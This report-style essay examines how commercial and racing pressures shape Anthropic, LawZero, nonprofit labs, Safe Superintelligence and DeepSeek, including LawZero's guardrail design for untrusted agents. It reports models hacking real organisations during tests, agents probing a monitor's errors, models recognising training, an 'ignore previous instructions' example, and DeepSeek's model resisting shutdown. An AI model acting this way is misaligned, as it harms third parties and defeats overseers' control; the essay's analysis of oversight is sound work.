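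International Business Times reports that Anthropic told investors the damages from a catastrophic AI incident could be too large to insure. The people harmed, rather than Anthropic's shareholders, could therefore bear much of the cost.

### The argument for competing

Anthropic's founders expected other companies to build very powerful AI whether or not they took part. They argued that a company that cared about safety would do more good among the leading developers than outside that group. It could study the most capable models and show rivals and lawmakers by example that precautions were commercially viable. Amodei calls this a race to the top. According to the *Public Benefit Report*, one of the company's goals is for AI safety to become a universal practice backed by law.

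The spread of safety frameworks is the best evidence for this argument. Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. OpenAI followed with its Preparedness Framework that December, and Google DeepMind with its own framework in May 2024. California's 2025 act, which Anthropic supported, requires large frontier developers to publish a framework. But Anthropic doesn't deserve all the credit, because the organisation now called METR was already promoting the idea to several developers, and the British government had asked leading companies to publish their safety policies before its AI summit in November 2023.

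Restricted releases may be a second example. In April 2026 Anthropic offered Mythos Preview, a model with unusual hacking ability, only to selected organisations for security work, according to Financial Express' *From AI safety startup to Wall Street* (2026). OpenAI later limited GPT-6 Cyber to approved security customers. OpenAI might have done this anyway, since selling such a model to everyone would risk lawsuits and regulation.

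Rivals can copy a loosened rule as easily as a strict one. OpenAI's April 2025 framework let it relax some safeguards in response to competitors, and ten months later Anthropic made its promise to pause conditional on competition. Developers that don't share Anthropic's aims may not copy its precautions. In an Associated Press story carried by La Nación, Sarah Kreps of Cornell University asks whether Anthropic and OpenAI will rethink some of their restrictions if open Chinese models will tell users whatever they want.

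A careful competitor also adds to the race. OpenAI spent much of 2026 trying to catch up with Anthropic, so Anthropic's success put pressure on a rival to hurry. In Gan's model, a third racing laboratory made catastrophe considerably more likely, so Anthropic's example might have to do a great deal of good to make up for its presence. Because nobody can observe the same industry without Anthropic, the evidence supports only the modest claim that it has helped spread written policies and some testing practices. Anthropic has not shown that rivals will copy a precaution if doing so means losing their position.

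### The end of the unconditional pause pledge

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy worked like the rules for laboratories that handle dangerous germs. It sorted models into AI Safety Levels according to how much harm they could do, and each higher level required stronger security and tighter limits on use. Anthropic promised that if a model became more dangerous than its safeguards could handle, the company would stop training more powerful models until the safeguards caught up, regardless of competitors' progress.

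The policy did affect products. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with its third level of safeguards because it couldn't rule out that the model would help someone make a biological or chemical weapon. The safeguards included filters for dangerous requests and tighter security for the model's parameters. Anthropic could meet this requirement without delaying the model for long, so meeting it was an easier test than a pause would have been.

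Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped the unconditional promise. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The new version replaced much of the old system with published safety goals and regular risk reports. It also separated what Anthropic would do alone from what it thought the whole industry should do.

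Anthropic's main reason was that if a careful developer stopped alone, the least careful ones would set the pace. The developer that stopped would also lose the chance to study the strongest models. Anthropic added that a single company could be unable to provide some of the safeguards it might later need, especially against theft by foreign governments.

Whether Anthropic's first reason is right depends partly on who can cause a disaster. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, only the winner of the race can, and an irrevocable promise helped a lot when the lead was small. One laboratory's restraint achieved much less in Gan's model, where any developer can cause a disaster. Gan's assumption looks more realistic when several developers have models that can break into other companies, so Anthropic's case is better than its critics allow.

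But the old promise was valuable because it applied even when stopping would hurt the company. The new one allows Anthropic to keep going in that situation. A developer with a large lead can pause without falling behind, but Anthropic's rivals are only months behind, so it may never have a lead it considers significant. The change also fits this report's definition of race-driven, because when Anthropic will stop now depends partly on what its rivals do.

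Anthropic still compares well with its competitors. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against dangerous AI development, ranked Anthropic first in its 2026 safety index, with a C+, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*. But the reviewers also named Anthropic among four companies that had weakened or dropped promises to pause.

### Break-ins during tests

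On 30 July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three real organisations during tests of their hacking ability. Anadolu Agency reported that the models were Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and an internal model, that the tests had been set up wrongly, and that the incidents dated back to April. Mythos 5 had placed a malicious software package in a public code library, and the package ran on 15 systems. Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident in September.

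These incidents seem less serious than the attack on Hugging Face by hundreds of OpenAI's agents, but they are still containment failures at the developer that talks most about safety. The earliest happened more than three months before the public heard about it, so Anthropic was slow either to notice it or to disclose it.

Anthropic had argued that its safeguards made a training pause like OpenAI's unnecessary. But its 31 August post, *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), described a narrower pause. The company had stopped external evaluations of hacking ability and, for several weeks, paused its higher-risk training environments, the simulated settings where models learn by trial and error.

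The pause in training was a real precaution, though a smaller sacrifice than stopping all work on a new model. Stopping the external evaluations prevented another badly configured test from reaching the internet, but it also reduced outside scrutiny of what the models could do.

### The dispute with the Pentagon

Anthropic accepted a clearer commercial cost in its dispute with the American government. It opposed the use of its models for mass surveillance of Americans and for fully autonomous weapons, and the administration responded by restricting its government business, according to Financial Express. *Anthropic Confidentially Files for What Could Be the Largest IPO Ever* reported that Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, sanctioned the company under two supply-chain laws. Anthropic largely won a court ruling in August, but in September an appeals court upheld a separate designation of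 the company as a supply-chain risk.

Refusing such a powerful customer is good evidence that Anthropic will give up some business for its principles. DeepMind would have needed Google's consent to do the same. But Anthropic could afford to lose government contracts because its revenue was growing so fast, from $1.16 billion in the first half of 2025 to $16.28 billion in the first half of 2026. The dispute also concerned how customers may use a finished model. Slowing development of the next model would threaten the growth that lets Anthropic afford such refusals.

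### Pacing the frontier

In September 2026 a researcher, Jacob Coxon, resigned from Anthropic and accused it and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives". Amodei responded with an essay, "We Must Pace the Frontier" (Times Leader, *Anthropic’s IPO launch filled with contradictions*). He argued that even an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the danger, provided developers used the time for research on keeping AI under control (quoted in Moran 2026, *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street*).

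The essay proposed that outside evaluators work inside AI companies, that the companies coordinate their pace, and that governments cooperate internationally. Anthropic committed only to the evaluators. Coordination requires other companies, so Anthropic could hardly have promised it alone, but it could have promised to slow its own pace somewhat. Mowshowitz found no such promise in the filing six weeks later.

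Altman pledged to match Anthropic's commitment on evaluators, which is the most direct example so far of Anthropic setting a norm. But a month later, OpenAI was still finalising its contracts with outside assessors.

METR found that Anthropic was developing its systems about twice as fast as a year earlier, largely because AI was doing more of the work. Anthropic deserves credit for letting outsiders measure this and make it public, but the finding is hard to reconcile with a slowdown.

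Amodei answered, in a CNBC interview on the day of the listing, that Anthropic could have gone much faster. He compared the company to a driver who used to travel at 60 miles an hour, could now do 200, and chooses to do 90, using the rest of the gain to build the model properly. Outsiders can't check the 200 figure, because Anthropic never reached that speed. Even at 90, the company would be moving 50% faster than before, and its safety research would have to speed up by as much to keep pace.

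## What is LawZero building, and would it be safer?

LawZero, a nonprofit in Montreal, is trying to build a highly capable AI with no goals of its own. OpenAI and Anthropic, by contrast, build agents, AI systems that pursue goals by taking actions, and then try to keep them under control. LawZero's researchers give good reasons to think an AI without its own goals would be less likely to deceive people or resist control, but their argument is theoretical so far. One of LawZero's main plans is to have the system supervise other developers' agents, and the argument covers less of the risk in that use.

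### Money, people and plans

Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist whose research helped make today's AI possible, launched LawZero in June 2025. It grew out of Mila, the Quebec AI institute he also founded. Bengio is the scientific director, and he and Sam Ramadori, the executive director, are co-presidents. Ten of the 16 researchers on its main technical paper list LawZero as an affiliation, and the others come from universities and outside research groups.

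LawZero's early donors included the Future of Life Institute, the Skype engineer Jaan Tallinn and Eric Schmidt's Schmidt Sciences, according to BGR's *LawZero Will Be An 'Honest' AI That Protects You From Rogue Agents*, which mistakenly calls them investors. LawZero had US$30 million at its launch and more than US$35 million by August 2025, when the Gates Foundation added a grant of undisclosed size, according to *Gates Foundation backs Bengio's LawZero for AI safety research* (Hemmadi, 2025). In July 2026, LawZero announced a donation of computing from Nvidia, which sells chips to most of the leading AI companies (LawZero, 2026).

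The largest funding commitment to LawZero came on 16 September 2026, when Canada and Germany offered up to C$300 million (LawZero, 2026), roughly six times what it had raised by August 2025. BetaKit's *Yoshua Bengio’s LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany* described the money as secured, but "up to" means the governments could pay less. LawZero plans to spend it on hiring more researchers, opening an office in Berlin and setting up computing in Canada with two Canadian companies, Hypertec and 5C.

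### Turning claims into evidence

Companies usually train a language model to continue human writing and then reward it for answers that people like. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) argues that both stages can produce goals that nobody intended, which LawZero calls implicit agency. Human writing is full of people who want to survive, win or mislead others, and a model that learns to imitate them may acquire similar aims. Rewarding the model for popular answers can teach it to influence the people who judge its answers.

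*The Scientist AI*, by Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, describes agency as depending on ways to act, goals and intelligence. LawZero wants to limit the first two while increasing intelligence. In an interview with the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours, Bengio said that researchers can get safety if they can "bake honesty into AI".

The central part of Scientist AI is a predictor. A user gives it a statement, such as "It will rain in Montreal on 1 January 2030", and it returns the probability that the statement is true. Before training, software rewrites ordinary text as a record of who claimed what, and when. For example, the dataset would record that the Flat Earth Society wrote that the Earth is constantly accelerating upwards, which is true whether or not the Earth is accelerating. Only direct measurements, proven statements and the results of running computer programs would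 enter the data as facts.

This alone would teach the predictor only what people say. The training procedure also treats the claim itself ("the Earth is accelerating upwards") as an unknown whose probability the predictor has to estimate. A true claim often helps to explain why unconnected sources agree, so the predictor can learn about the world from what people wrote.

These estimates are meant to approximate the Bayesian posterior, the probability that results from combining starting assumptions with all the evidence. Suppose the predictor starts by giving a drug a 10% chance of working, and a laboratory is four times as likely to report success if the drug works as if it doesn't. One report raises the odds from 1:9 to 4:9, a probability of 31%. Three independent reports raise them to 64:9, or 88%. If all three copy the same press release, they count as one report, and the probability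 stays at 31%. A model that learned only how often people repeat the claim would not distinguish these two cases.

Honesty here means that the predictor's estimates don't depend on the effects they will have. An honest predictor can still be wrong if its data or starting assumptions are poor. For harder questions, a second model called the explainer suggests intermediate statements, like steps in a proof. The predictor estimates how likely each statement is, and the system averages the results over several sets of statements. People can read these statements to check how the system reached its answer.

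### Predicting without steering

Even an accurate predictor might have a reason to influence events. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* gives the example of a player on Brazil's team who predicts that Brazil will lose the World Cup, then throws the game to make the prediction come true.

LawZero's answer is a rule called consequence invariance. During training, no reward, penalty or choice between versions may depend on what a prediction causes after someone uses it. For example, the trainers can penalise the predictor for a poor forecast of a bank failure, but they can't reward it because the forecast helped prevent the failure. They fix the dataset before training starts. If they later learn what a prediction caused, they can include this information only as an ordinary observation in the data for a new training run.

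Formally, the rule concerns swaps between possible futures that share the same past and were equally likely under the starting assumptions. If *Q* is the predictor, σ is a swap and *J* is the error that training is meant to reduce, then *J*(*Q*) must equal *J*(σ*Q*). If a trainer preferred one of the swapped futures, the swap would change the predictor's error and the two sides would no longer be equal.

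In one of the paper's examples, a number moves up or down at random, and the published prediction affects the odds of each. A consequence-invariant predictor must treat positions above and below zero as mirror images, so it can't push the number towards 5 from both sides. It could still push the number towards zero, which is its own mirror image. The rule therefore excludes many kinds of steering, but not all.

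Self-fulfilling forecasts cause a related problem. If an influential system announced a 5% chance of a run on a bank, depositors might stay calm, but if it announced 90%, they might rush to withdraw their money. Either forecast could be reasonable once people had reacted to it, so accuracy alone can't determine which one to publish. In LawZero's design, ordinary code around the predictor, called the scaffold, chooses between such forecasts using written criteria, such as a lower risk of harm. The system's choice still influences what happens, but auditors can see how it chose.

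### Why training should rarely go wrong

Training could still produce a dangerous predictor by accident. Bengio and colleagues call a predictor dangerous if it raises the odds of a specified harm above a chosen limit, even with a guardrail checking its answers. They consider harms that need many coordinated mistakes. For example, a predictor might have to underestimate the danger of dozens of separate steps to help an AI escape human oversight. Most possible errors wouldn't contribute to any such plan.

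Their main result is a short inequality:

chance of a dangerous predictor ≤ *C* × *R*

*R* is the largest share of dangerous predictors among randomly initialised ones with similar overall error. *C* is the largest factor by which training can multiply that share. If *R* were one in a trillion and *C* were 1,000, the chance that the trained predictor is dangerous would be at most one in a billion. The proof is simple, so the argument depends on whether both numbers are small. LawZero's researchers expect *C* to be small because training never receives a signal about which predictors would cause harm.

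They illustrate why *R* might be tiny with a predictor that checks a mental-health chatbot. Seriously harming 100 users might require the predictor to misjudge 100 messages to each of them. If each mistake had an independent 1% chance, the chance of all 10,000 would be 10^-20,000. The researchers call this figure illustrative, and the theorem doesn't assume independence. But neural networks' errors often share a cause. If a gap in the training data made the predictor underrate the danger of friendly messages, it could make all 10,000 mistakes together, with a chance much closer to 1%. The researchers acknowledge in an appendix that the estimate can fail if training barely penalises the harmful errors.

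Nobody can calculate *R* or *C* directly. Testers could show that *R* is too large by finding many dangerous predictors, but failing to find any wouldn't prove that they are rare. Bengio and colleagues also offer a fallback that doesn't need *C*. With enough computing, the predictor should approach the Bayesian posterior, and if the posterior is safe, the predictor will be too. However, a developer couldn't learn from this how much computing is enough or whether the predictor is safe before it reaches that point.

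| What the argument assumes | Where it could fail |
|---|---|
| Software can separate claims from facts | The paper sets out requirements for this software but no finished method |
| Nobody has selected the data to push the predictor towards harm | An attacker might corrupt the data or the software that sorts it |
| "X is true" keeps its ordinary meaning where the data contain few verified facts | LawZero still has to test this |
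| The data contain enough information to recognise the danger | A new kind of danger may leave little trace in past data |
| Many small, acceptable risks don't add up to a large one | Developers would have to check this for each use |
| Withholding an answer is the safe choice | In a medical emergency, silence can do harm |

### A guardrail for agents

In *Introducing LawZero*, Bengio proposed using the predictor as a guardrail for untrusted agents. It would check the actions they propose and reject any that seem likely to cause harm.

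Suppose an agent working for a hospital proposes deleting old files to free up storage. The scaffold uses the predictor to estimate the probability that the hospital permanently loses patient records, which is 3% if the agent deletes the files and 0.1% if it does nothing. The 2026 paper compares odds, meaning the probability of harm divided by the probability of no harm. Deleting the files would multiply the odds by about 31. If the designers have chosen to block anything that raises the odds by half or more, the scaffold blocks the deletion. The agent then proposes moving the files to a backup drive, for which the predictor estimates a 0.12% probability of loss. That raises the odds by only a fifth, so the scaffold allows it.

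In the paper's notation, the scaffold blocks an output when logit(risk if released) − logit(risk if withheld) ≥ α, where logit is the natural logarithm of the odds. Here α is about 0.41, and the deletion scores 3.43. The paper applies this rule to releasing predictions, but the comparison also works for an action if doing nothing is safe. In LawZero's example, a user asks whether a recipe would produce a deadly toxin. The predictor estimates a 55% chance that the recipe would work and a 30% risk of harm from giving that answer, so the system withholds the answer.

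Small risks can also add up in the hospital example. Twenty steps that each raised the odds of harm by a fifth would together raise them 38-fold, a larger increase than the one from the deletion that the guardrail blocked. The predictor has no memory of earlier questions, so the scaffold would have to supply the previous steps each time. The rule is also lenient when danger is already high. An action that raised the risk from 30% to 35% would pass because it increases the odds by only about a quarter, although it adds more percentage points of risk than the blocked deletion. Designers could address this with an absolute limit.

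A capable agent could find and exploit any harmful errors the predictor makes by proposing thousands of actions and learning which ones pass. LawZero argues that accidental errors rarely line up in a way that permits a catastrophe, but its argument leaves out deliberately deceptive queries. The researchers hope that recording text as claims will help, because "ignore previous instructions" becomes a record that somebody wrote those words. This should help against commands hidden in text, but an agent could still describe a harmful action as routine maintenance.

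The guardrail also works only where developers switch it on. A better monitor alone wouldn't have stopped the attack on Hugging Face, because OpenAI wasn't using its existing tools on those tests.

### What LawZero has tested

LawZero hasn't yet shown publicly how well its design works in practice. The July 2026 paper contains mathematics and arguments but no experiments. As of 25 November 2026, the only experiments on LawZero's list of research used other developers' models, from the Llama, Olmo and Qwen families. These have 8 to 32 billion parameters, probably far fewer than frontier models have.

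The researchers disturbed the models' internal activity during one sentence, then asked the models which sentence it was. All the models could tell, often with perfect accuracy. Developers sometimes use similar disturbances in training, so a model might learn to recognise training and behave differently during it. That would be a serious problem for safety tests, but the experiment is little evidence about whether Scientist AI would avoid it. The list includes no results from a trained Scientist AI of any size.

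Bengio and colleagues suggest testing the design by retraining an existing language model on data that separates claims from facts. If the retrained model were more honest and reasoned at least as well, that would be useful evidence for the design. LawZero would have to train the real predictor from scratch, because an existing model has already learned from ordinary text. That helps explain why LawZero wants so much computing power of its own. Its researchers argue that, with the same data and computing power, the predictor could predict text as well as an ordinary language model, but they haven't tested this either.

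The predictor by itself would probably be less likely to have hidden goals than an equally capable agent, because LawZero's method removes two plausible sources of them, imitation of people and rewards for results. It is much less certain that the method can produce a predictor as capable as a frontier model.

### Could it become an agent anyway?

A predictor that can search the web or run programs starts to resemble an agent, because something has to decide what to search for. LawZero answers that the part that acts can be separate from the part that has to stay honest. The scaffold decides when to use a tool, under rules that people can inspect, and new documents go through the same process to separate claims from facts. LawZero's researchers would also let a trained component choose searches, if it is rewarded only for making the predictor more accurate. That component could still learn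 that breaking into a private database improves the predictor's answers, so it would need a guardrail too.

Other people could easily turn the predictor into an agent. A programmer could write a loop that lists possible actions, uses the predictor to find the one most likely to achieve a goal, carries it out and starts again. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantees don't rule this out. A person would at least have written down the goal, but it could still be a terrible one. LawZero can keep the guardrail in place while the predictor runs on its own computers. Anyone who stole or downloaded the model's parameters could remove the guardrail, so LawZero would have to keep a capable predictor as secure as any company's frontier model.

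LawZero may eventually want its own agents. Its researchers list safety cases for agents built around the predictor as future work. They rule out training the predictor itself through trial and error in the world, because that would bring back the pressure to steer that they are trying to remove.

Customers may prefer agents, because a company that wants software written or a trip booked can't do much with a list of probabilities. LawZero replies that its wider system can act even if the predictor doesn't. It also expects the predictor to be useful for suggesting scientific hypotheses and checking other AIs. BGR points out that LawZero would have to persuade companies such as OpenAI and Google to test and use its guardrail. They might do so if it prevented expensive accidents, but would have less reason to if it often blocked work their customers wanted.

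### What the nonprofit form contributes

LawZero has said that it chose to be a nonprofit to stay "insulated from market and government pressures", BetaKit reported. Freedom from the market suits its design. Companies often compare versions of a product and keep the one customers use more. Consequence invariance forbids choosing predictors this way, because customers' behaviour is a consequence of the predictor's answers. This rule would be expensive for a subscription business to follow, but a nonprofit with patient donors can afford it.

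Bengio's beliefs about agents probably explain LawZero's choice of research better than its nonprofit status does, though. He and a dozen co-authors described Scientist AI in a paper in February 2025, four months before he launched LawZero, so the idea didn't come from its legal form. OpenAI was also a nonprofit when its leaders decided that they needed far more computing to stay at the frontier, and a different leader could keep LawZero a nonprofit but change its research. Bengio also wants companies and governments to stop developing ever more capable AI, and has urged researchers at AI companies to reconsider their work, according to CBS News' *"We're racing towards huge dangers," AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio says*.

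LawZero is less insulated from governments than it was in 2025. Canada and Germany could supply most of its money, and both want more from it than safety. In LawZero's September announcement, Evan Solomon, Canada's AI minister, said the investment would help ensure the next generation of AI is built "on Canadian terms". Mélanie Joly, the industry minister, spoke of jobs and helping Canadian industries compete. Karsten Wildberger, Germany's digital minister, said the project would strengthen "our technological sovereignty".

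These remarks match the two countries' wider plans. The Government of Canada's *Canada and Germany deepen their collaboration on advanced technologies* (2025) linked their joint work on language models to productivity and competitiveness. Two months later, its *Canada and Germany sign AI joint declaration and launch Sovereign Technology Alliance* (2026) described a shared commitment to "secure, resilient and sovereign AI capabilities". Press releases are weak evidence of what officials will demand in private, but they show how ministers may later judge whether the money was well spent.

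Neither government needs a financial return, and Wildberger praised Scientist AI for not pursuing its own goals. Solomon has said that safety research "must evolve alongside capability", according to The Logic. LawZero could satisfy both ministers with slow, careful research if they are patient. The pressure would increase if rival countries' agents were transforming their economies while LawZero was still testing a predictor. By then it would have to pay for staff in two countries and a computing centre, and its early donors gave far too little to replace government support.

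## Which other developers stand outside the commercial race?

Besides LawZero, developers that try to avoid commercial pressure include charities, universities and government institutes that build language models. Two private companies, Safe Superintelligence and DeepSeek, also long avoided pressure to earn revenue. The charities and universities are far behind the frontier. They mostly let anyone download their models, which they see as a public service. DeepSeek is much closer to the frontier, but it took outside money for the first time in 2026 and is preparing to sell shares to the public.

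| Developer | Main funders | Legal form | Largest recent model | Distance from the frontier | Published safety work |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) | Paul Allen, the US National Science Foundation, Nvidia | Nonprofit | Olmo 3, 32 billion parameters (2025) | Far behind | Tools that flag harmful requests and trace answers to training data |
| EleutherAI | Foundations and AI companies | Nonprofit | GPT-NeoX, 20 billion (2022) | Years | Research on how models work and on keeping dangerous knowledge out of them |
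| Apertus | Swiss public funds | Joint project of two public universities and a national computing centre | Apertus, 70 billion (2025) | More than a year | Full account of its data and methods |
| BigScience (ended) | French public computing, Hugging Face | Temporary research collaboration | BLOOM, 176 billion (2022) | Years | Licence forbidding some harmful uses |
| Shanghai AI Laboratory | Chinese government bodies | State-backed institute | Intern-S1-Pro, about 1 trillion (2026) | Unclear | Risk framework and tests of many developers' models |
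| Technology Innovation Institute | Abu Dhabi government | State institute | Falcon-H1, 34 billion (2025) | More than a year | Mainly rules on acceptable use |
| Safe Superintelligence | Venture investors, Nvidia | Private company | None released | Unknown | None |
| DeepSeek | Its founder, Chinese companies, state investors | Private company | V4 Pro (2026) | Months | Outside evaluation that it paid for |

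### Charities that publish everything

Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen set up Ai2 in Seattle in 2014. Ai2 publishes the parameters, training data and code for its Olmo models, so other researchers can repeat each step of the training, or change one and see what happens. Ai2 presented the early versions mainly as scientific tools. According to GeekWire, Ai2 promoted Olmo 3, released in late 2025, for commercial use as well, and said the model outperformed Meta's Llama 3.1, which was then more than a year old.

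People who have worked at Ai2 disagree about how close it is to the frontier. In an interview that Ai2 published in May 2026, Peter Clark, the interim chief executive, said its projects showed that "you can be open and still operate at the frontier". In Interconnects' *Farewell Ai2*, Nathan Lambert, a researcher who worked on the Olmo models, described them as "obviously being far from the frontier in performance", even compared with others of the same size. He thinks openly published methods for the later stages of training are falling further behind. Clark may have meant the frontier of research ideas, but Lambert is more convincing about the models because he was criticizing work he had reason to praise.

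Ai2 has also lost people to a richer competitor. Its previous chief executive, Ali Farhadi, and several researchers left for Microsoft's superintelligence team in March 2026, according to labindex, an unofficial index of AI laboratories. Ai2 still has substantial support, including a combined $152 million from the National Science Foundation and Nvidia that Ai2's *NSF OMAI* describes as funding for fully open models. In October 2026 Ai2 released new software for training larger open models.

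EleutherAI began after OpenAI released GPT-3 without publishing its code. In response, Stella Biderman and other volunteers on an online chat server set out to build an open alternative, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *How Philanthropy Built, Lost, and Could Reclaim the A.I. Race* (2025). The group became a nonprofit in early 2023. Two years later, it had stopped trying to build the largest open models because developers with far bigger budgets were doing so, and had turned to studying how models make decisions and maintaining public training data.

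A prominent venture capitalist offered to raise $100 million for EleutherAI if it gave up its nonprofit status. EleutherAI refused, turning down more than 30 times its annual budget, which was less than $3 million at the time. Few developers can offer such good evidence that they aren't driven by profit.

Both organisations disclose more about how they build models than any leading company does, but disclosing this doesn't establish what a model could help a criminal do. Neither has announced a delay over safety. Olmo 3 came out months later than planned, but Lambert says the extra time let the team train a bigger model. Once they publish a model's parameters, they can no longer contain it or withdraw it after an incident.

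These developers have had little reason to behave differently so far, because a model that is weaker than ones people can already download adds very little danger.

### Public models and national independence

The most ambitious public project was BigScience, coordinated by the company Hugging Face. In 2022, its more than a thousand volunteer researchers trained a model called BLOOM on a French public supercomputer. BLOOM had 176 billion parameters, slightly more than GPT-3, which was already two years old. BigScience published the parameters under a licence that forbade certain harmful uses. This was a sincere attempt at caution, but such a licence mainly deters people who are worried about lawsuits.

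Apertus is a more recent Swiss project. ETH Zurich, EPFL and the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre released it in September 2025, after training it on text in more than 1,000 languages. Its developers left out material from websites whose owners had blocked AI companies' data collection, even if the owners blocked it only after the text had been gathered. This restraint probably made the model somewhat worse, but it protects copyright and privacy and has little to do with hacking or loss of control. At its release, Apertus lacked the extended reasoning that leading companies had been selling since late 2024.

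Abu Dhabi's Technology Innovation Institute released Falcon 180B in 2023, when it was one of the largest models anyone could download. Its later Falcon models have been much smaller. The institute sets acceptable-use rules for them, but has published relatively little about catastrophic risks.

Shanghai AI Laboratory has done much more. In 2025 it published a risk framework with Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing, and used it to test models from many developers for seven kinds of danger, including help with biological weapons, hacking and self-replication. The framework has "red lines" that no model should cross and lower "yellow lines" that call for extra precautions. No model crossed a red line, but most crossed the yellow line for persuasion. This is serious work on the second part of caution. The laboratory has kept publishing the parameters of its own large models and hasn't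 publicly reported stopping one because of the test results.

These public and nonprofit developers mostly see their purpose as countering the concentration of power. If the danger is that a few companies control AI, the obvious remedy is to give everyone else a model, and withholding one looks like siding with the companies. Biderman told The Chronicle of Philanthropy that she didn't want a model's developers to control who could study it. Public AI's *An Airbus for AI* (2025) proposes a joint laboratory for countries outside the United States and China, built on democratic values, cooperation and open infrastructure. Its stated aims don't include slower development, and it raises the question of whether governments will build public alternatives "in time".

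Governments that fund these models also want visible results. When the National Science Foundation and Nvidia funded Ai2, Ai2 quoted a statement about "securing U.S. global leadership" and itself promised to help ensure America's leadership in AI. At the next election, a minister can cite a national language model but not an accident that never happened. The Canadian and German ministers who praised LawZero's contribution to national independence had the same incentive to seek visible results.

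Ai2 and the Swiss universities face little pressure to race because nobody expects them to overtake OpenAI. The pressure would probably grow if a government gave them enough money to have a chance.

### Safe Superintelligence

Ilya Sutskever, formerly OpenAI's chief scientist, founded Safe Superintelligence (SSI) in June 2024 with Daniel Gross and Daniel Levy. Fortune (2024) reported that they promised "no distraction by management overhead or product cycles". According to FutureSearch's *When Will Safe Superintelligence Release a Model?* (2026), SSI had raised about $8 billion and employed roughly 50 people by the autumn of 2026, but had released no model, product or paper.

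Around $5 billion of that money reportedly came from Nvidia in July 2026. According to Verdict's *Nvidia to invest billions in Ilya Sutskever’s AI venture*, the two companies said the deal would increase SSI's computing power about tenfold, and Nvidia said it had invested after gaining unusual access to SSI's "closely guarded" research. Nvidia has therefore seen work that no outside safety researcher has reported examining. The public has only a few general descriptions, such as Sutskever's remark in The Decoder's *Nvidia invests in Ilya Sutskever's AI lab* that the research concerns "overlooked aspects of how the human brain functions".

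SSI is less exposed to commercial pressure than OpenAI. It has no customers to lose, and it reportedly turned down a takeover by Meta in 2025. But its investors will eventually want a return on a company last valued at about $32 billion. SSI hasn't published its investment terms, so it's unclear whether they can press management for one.

It is even harder to tell whether SSI is racing. Its website said that it would "advance capabilities as fast as possible while making sure our safety always remains ahead", according to Fortune (2025). A developer can hurry without trying to keep up with rivals, so the first half doesn't prove that SSI is racing. The second half is close to a pledge to pause if safety falls behind. But SSI hasn't explained how it would measure whether safety was ahead, so outsiders couldn't tell if it broke the pledge.

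Sutskever has also softened the plan to release nothing before superintelligence. FutureSearch cites an interview in which he said that even this approach would involve gradual release. Gradual release could make SSI safer, because other people would find flaws while its systems were still relatively weak, but it would also bring back some of the pressure to ship products that he left OpenAI to avoid.

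Declining to release intermediate models is a form of caution, since nobody can misuse a model that SSI keeps to itself. SSI has disclosed almost nothing about the other three parts, so it may have run excellent tests, delayed a training run or built a very secure computing system, or done none of these. Its silence may not help other developers slow down, either. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms find it harder to hold back when they can't see a rival's progress, and SSI's rivals know only that a famous researcher has ten times more computing power on the way.

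FutureSearch forecasts a 42% chance that SSI will have shown the public nothing by the end of 2028, and expects it to reach the frontier around 2031. Forecasts about such a secretive company are little more than informed guesses, but if these are roughly right, SSI won't provide useful evidence about caution for years.

### DeepSeek

Until 2026, DeepSeek was closer to the frontier than any other developer without outside investors. Liang Wenfeng, who made his fortune in hedge funds, paid for it himself. In June, The Information reported that Anthropic's Mythos model had "spooked" DeepSeek into raising money. If that account is right, DeepSeek gave up its financial independence to keep racing, much as OpenAI did in 2019.

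Liang at first gave up very little control. He put in about $3 billion of the $7.4 billion that DeepSeek raised in June, according to Mint's *DeepSeek becomes China’s most valuable AI startup after over $7.4 billion fundraise*. Most of the other investors had to join a partnership that he manages. The Decoder's *DeepSeek takes outside money for the first time* reported that they got no votes and can't sell for five years. China's state AI fund was the exception, investing directly and keeping its voting rights, but it contributed only about $150 million.

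DeepSeek's managers told potential investors that major research would come before short-term revenue, according to Fortune (2026). Mint reports that some investors still pressed the company to find more ways to charge its users, and that it began expanding the teams that build agents. Investors without votes were trying to influence the company within weeks of investing, or even before the round closed.

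By October DeepSeek needed far more money, and it raised 105.5 billion yuan (about $15.8 billion). It had doubled its target partway through because Nvidia's chips were getting more expensive and it wanted protection in case an AI bubble burst. These figures come from 智东西's *刚刚，梁文锋千亿融资细节曝光* (2026), a Chinese summary of The Information's *Behind DeepSeek’s $16 Billion Funding*. State investors supplied 27% of the new money, up from 2% in the June round. DeepSeek had also hired CITIC Securities to prepare a possible listing on Shanghai's STAR Market, according to Reuters' *DeepSeek wrapping up $15 billion fundraising to fuel AI race* (2026). Gonzalez (2026) reported in *China’s AI leader DeepSeek raises $15B* that analysts thought the round set the stage for an imminent listing.

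This moves DeepSeek into the same group as OpenAI, driven by both profit and racing, though Liang can still refuse his investors more easily than Altman can. The Chinese state also has an interest in how fast DeepSeek advances. DeepSeek has adopted Beijing's goal of technological self-sufficiency and has helped Huawei and other Chinese companies make chips that are better at running powerful models.

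DeepSeek has become more cautious about testing, even as the pressure on it has grown. It commissioned an evaluation from the consultancy Concordia AI for a fee agreed in advance, and gave up any right to review or block the findings. Concordia AI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026) examined the version released in August. According to dnoticias.pt's *Modelo de inteligência artificial da DeepSeek resistiu a tentativas de desativação* (2026), the assessment found substantial safety improvements over the April version, and found that the model had only a limited ability to copy itself or deceive its developers. In some tests, though, the model resisted attempts to shut it down.

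Publishing an independent report with such an unwelcome finding is a good sign. But the report came out on 26 November, more than three months after the model, so outsiders had no chance to raise the shutdown problem before people started using the model. An evaluation before release would have tested whether DeepSeek was willing to delay it.

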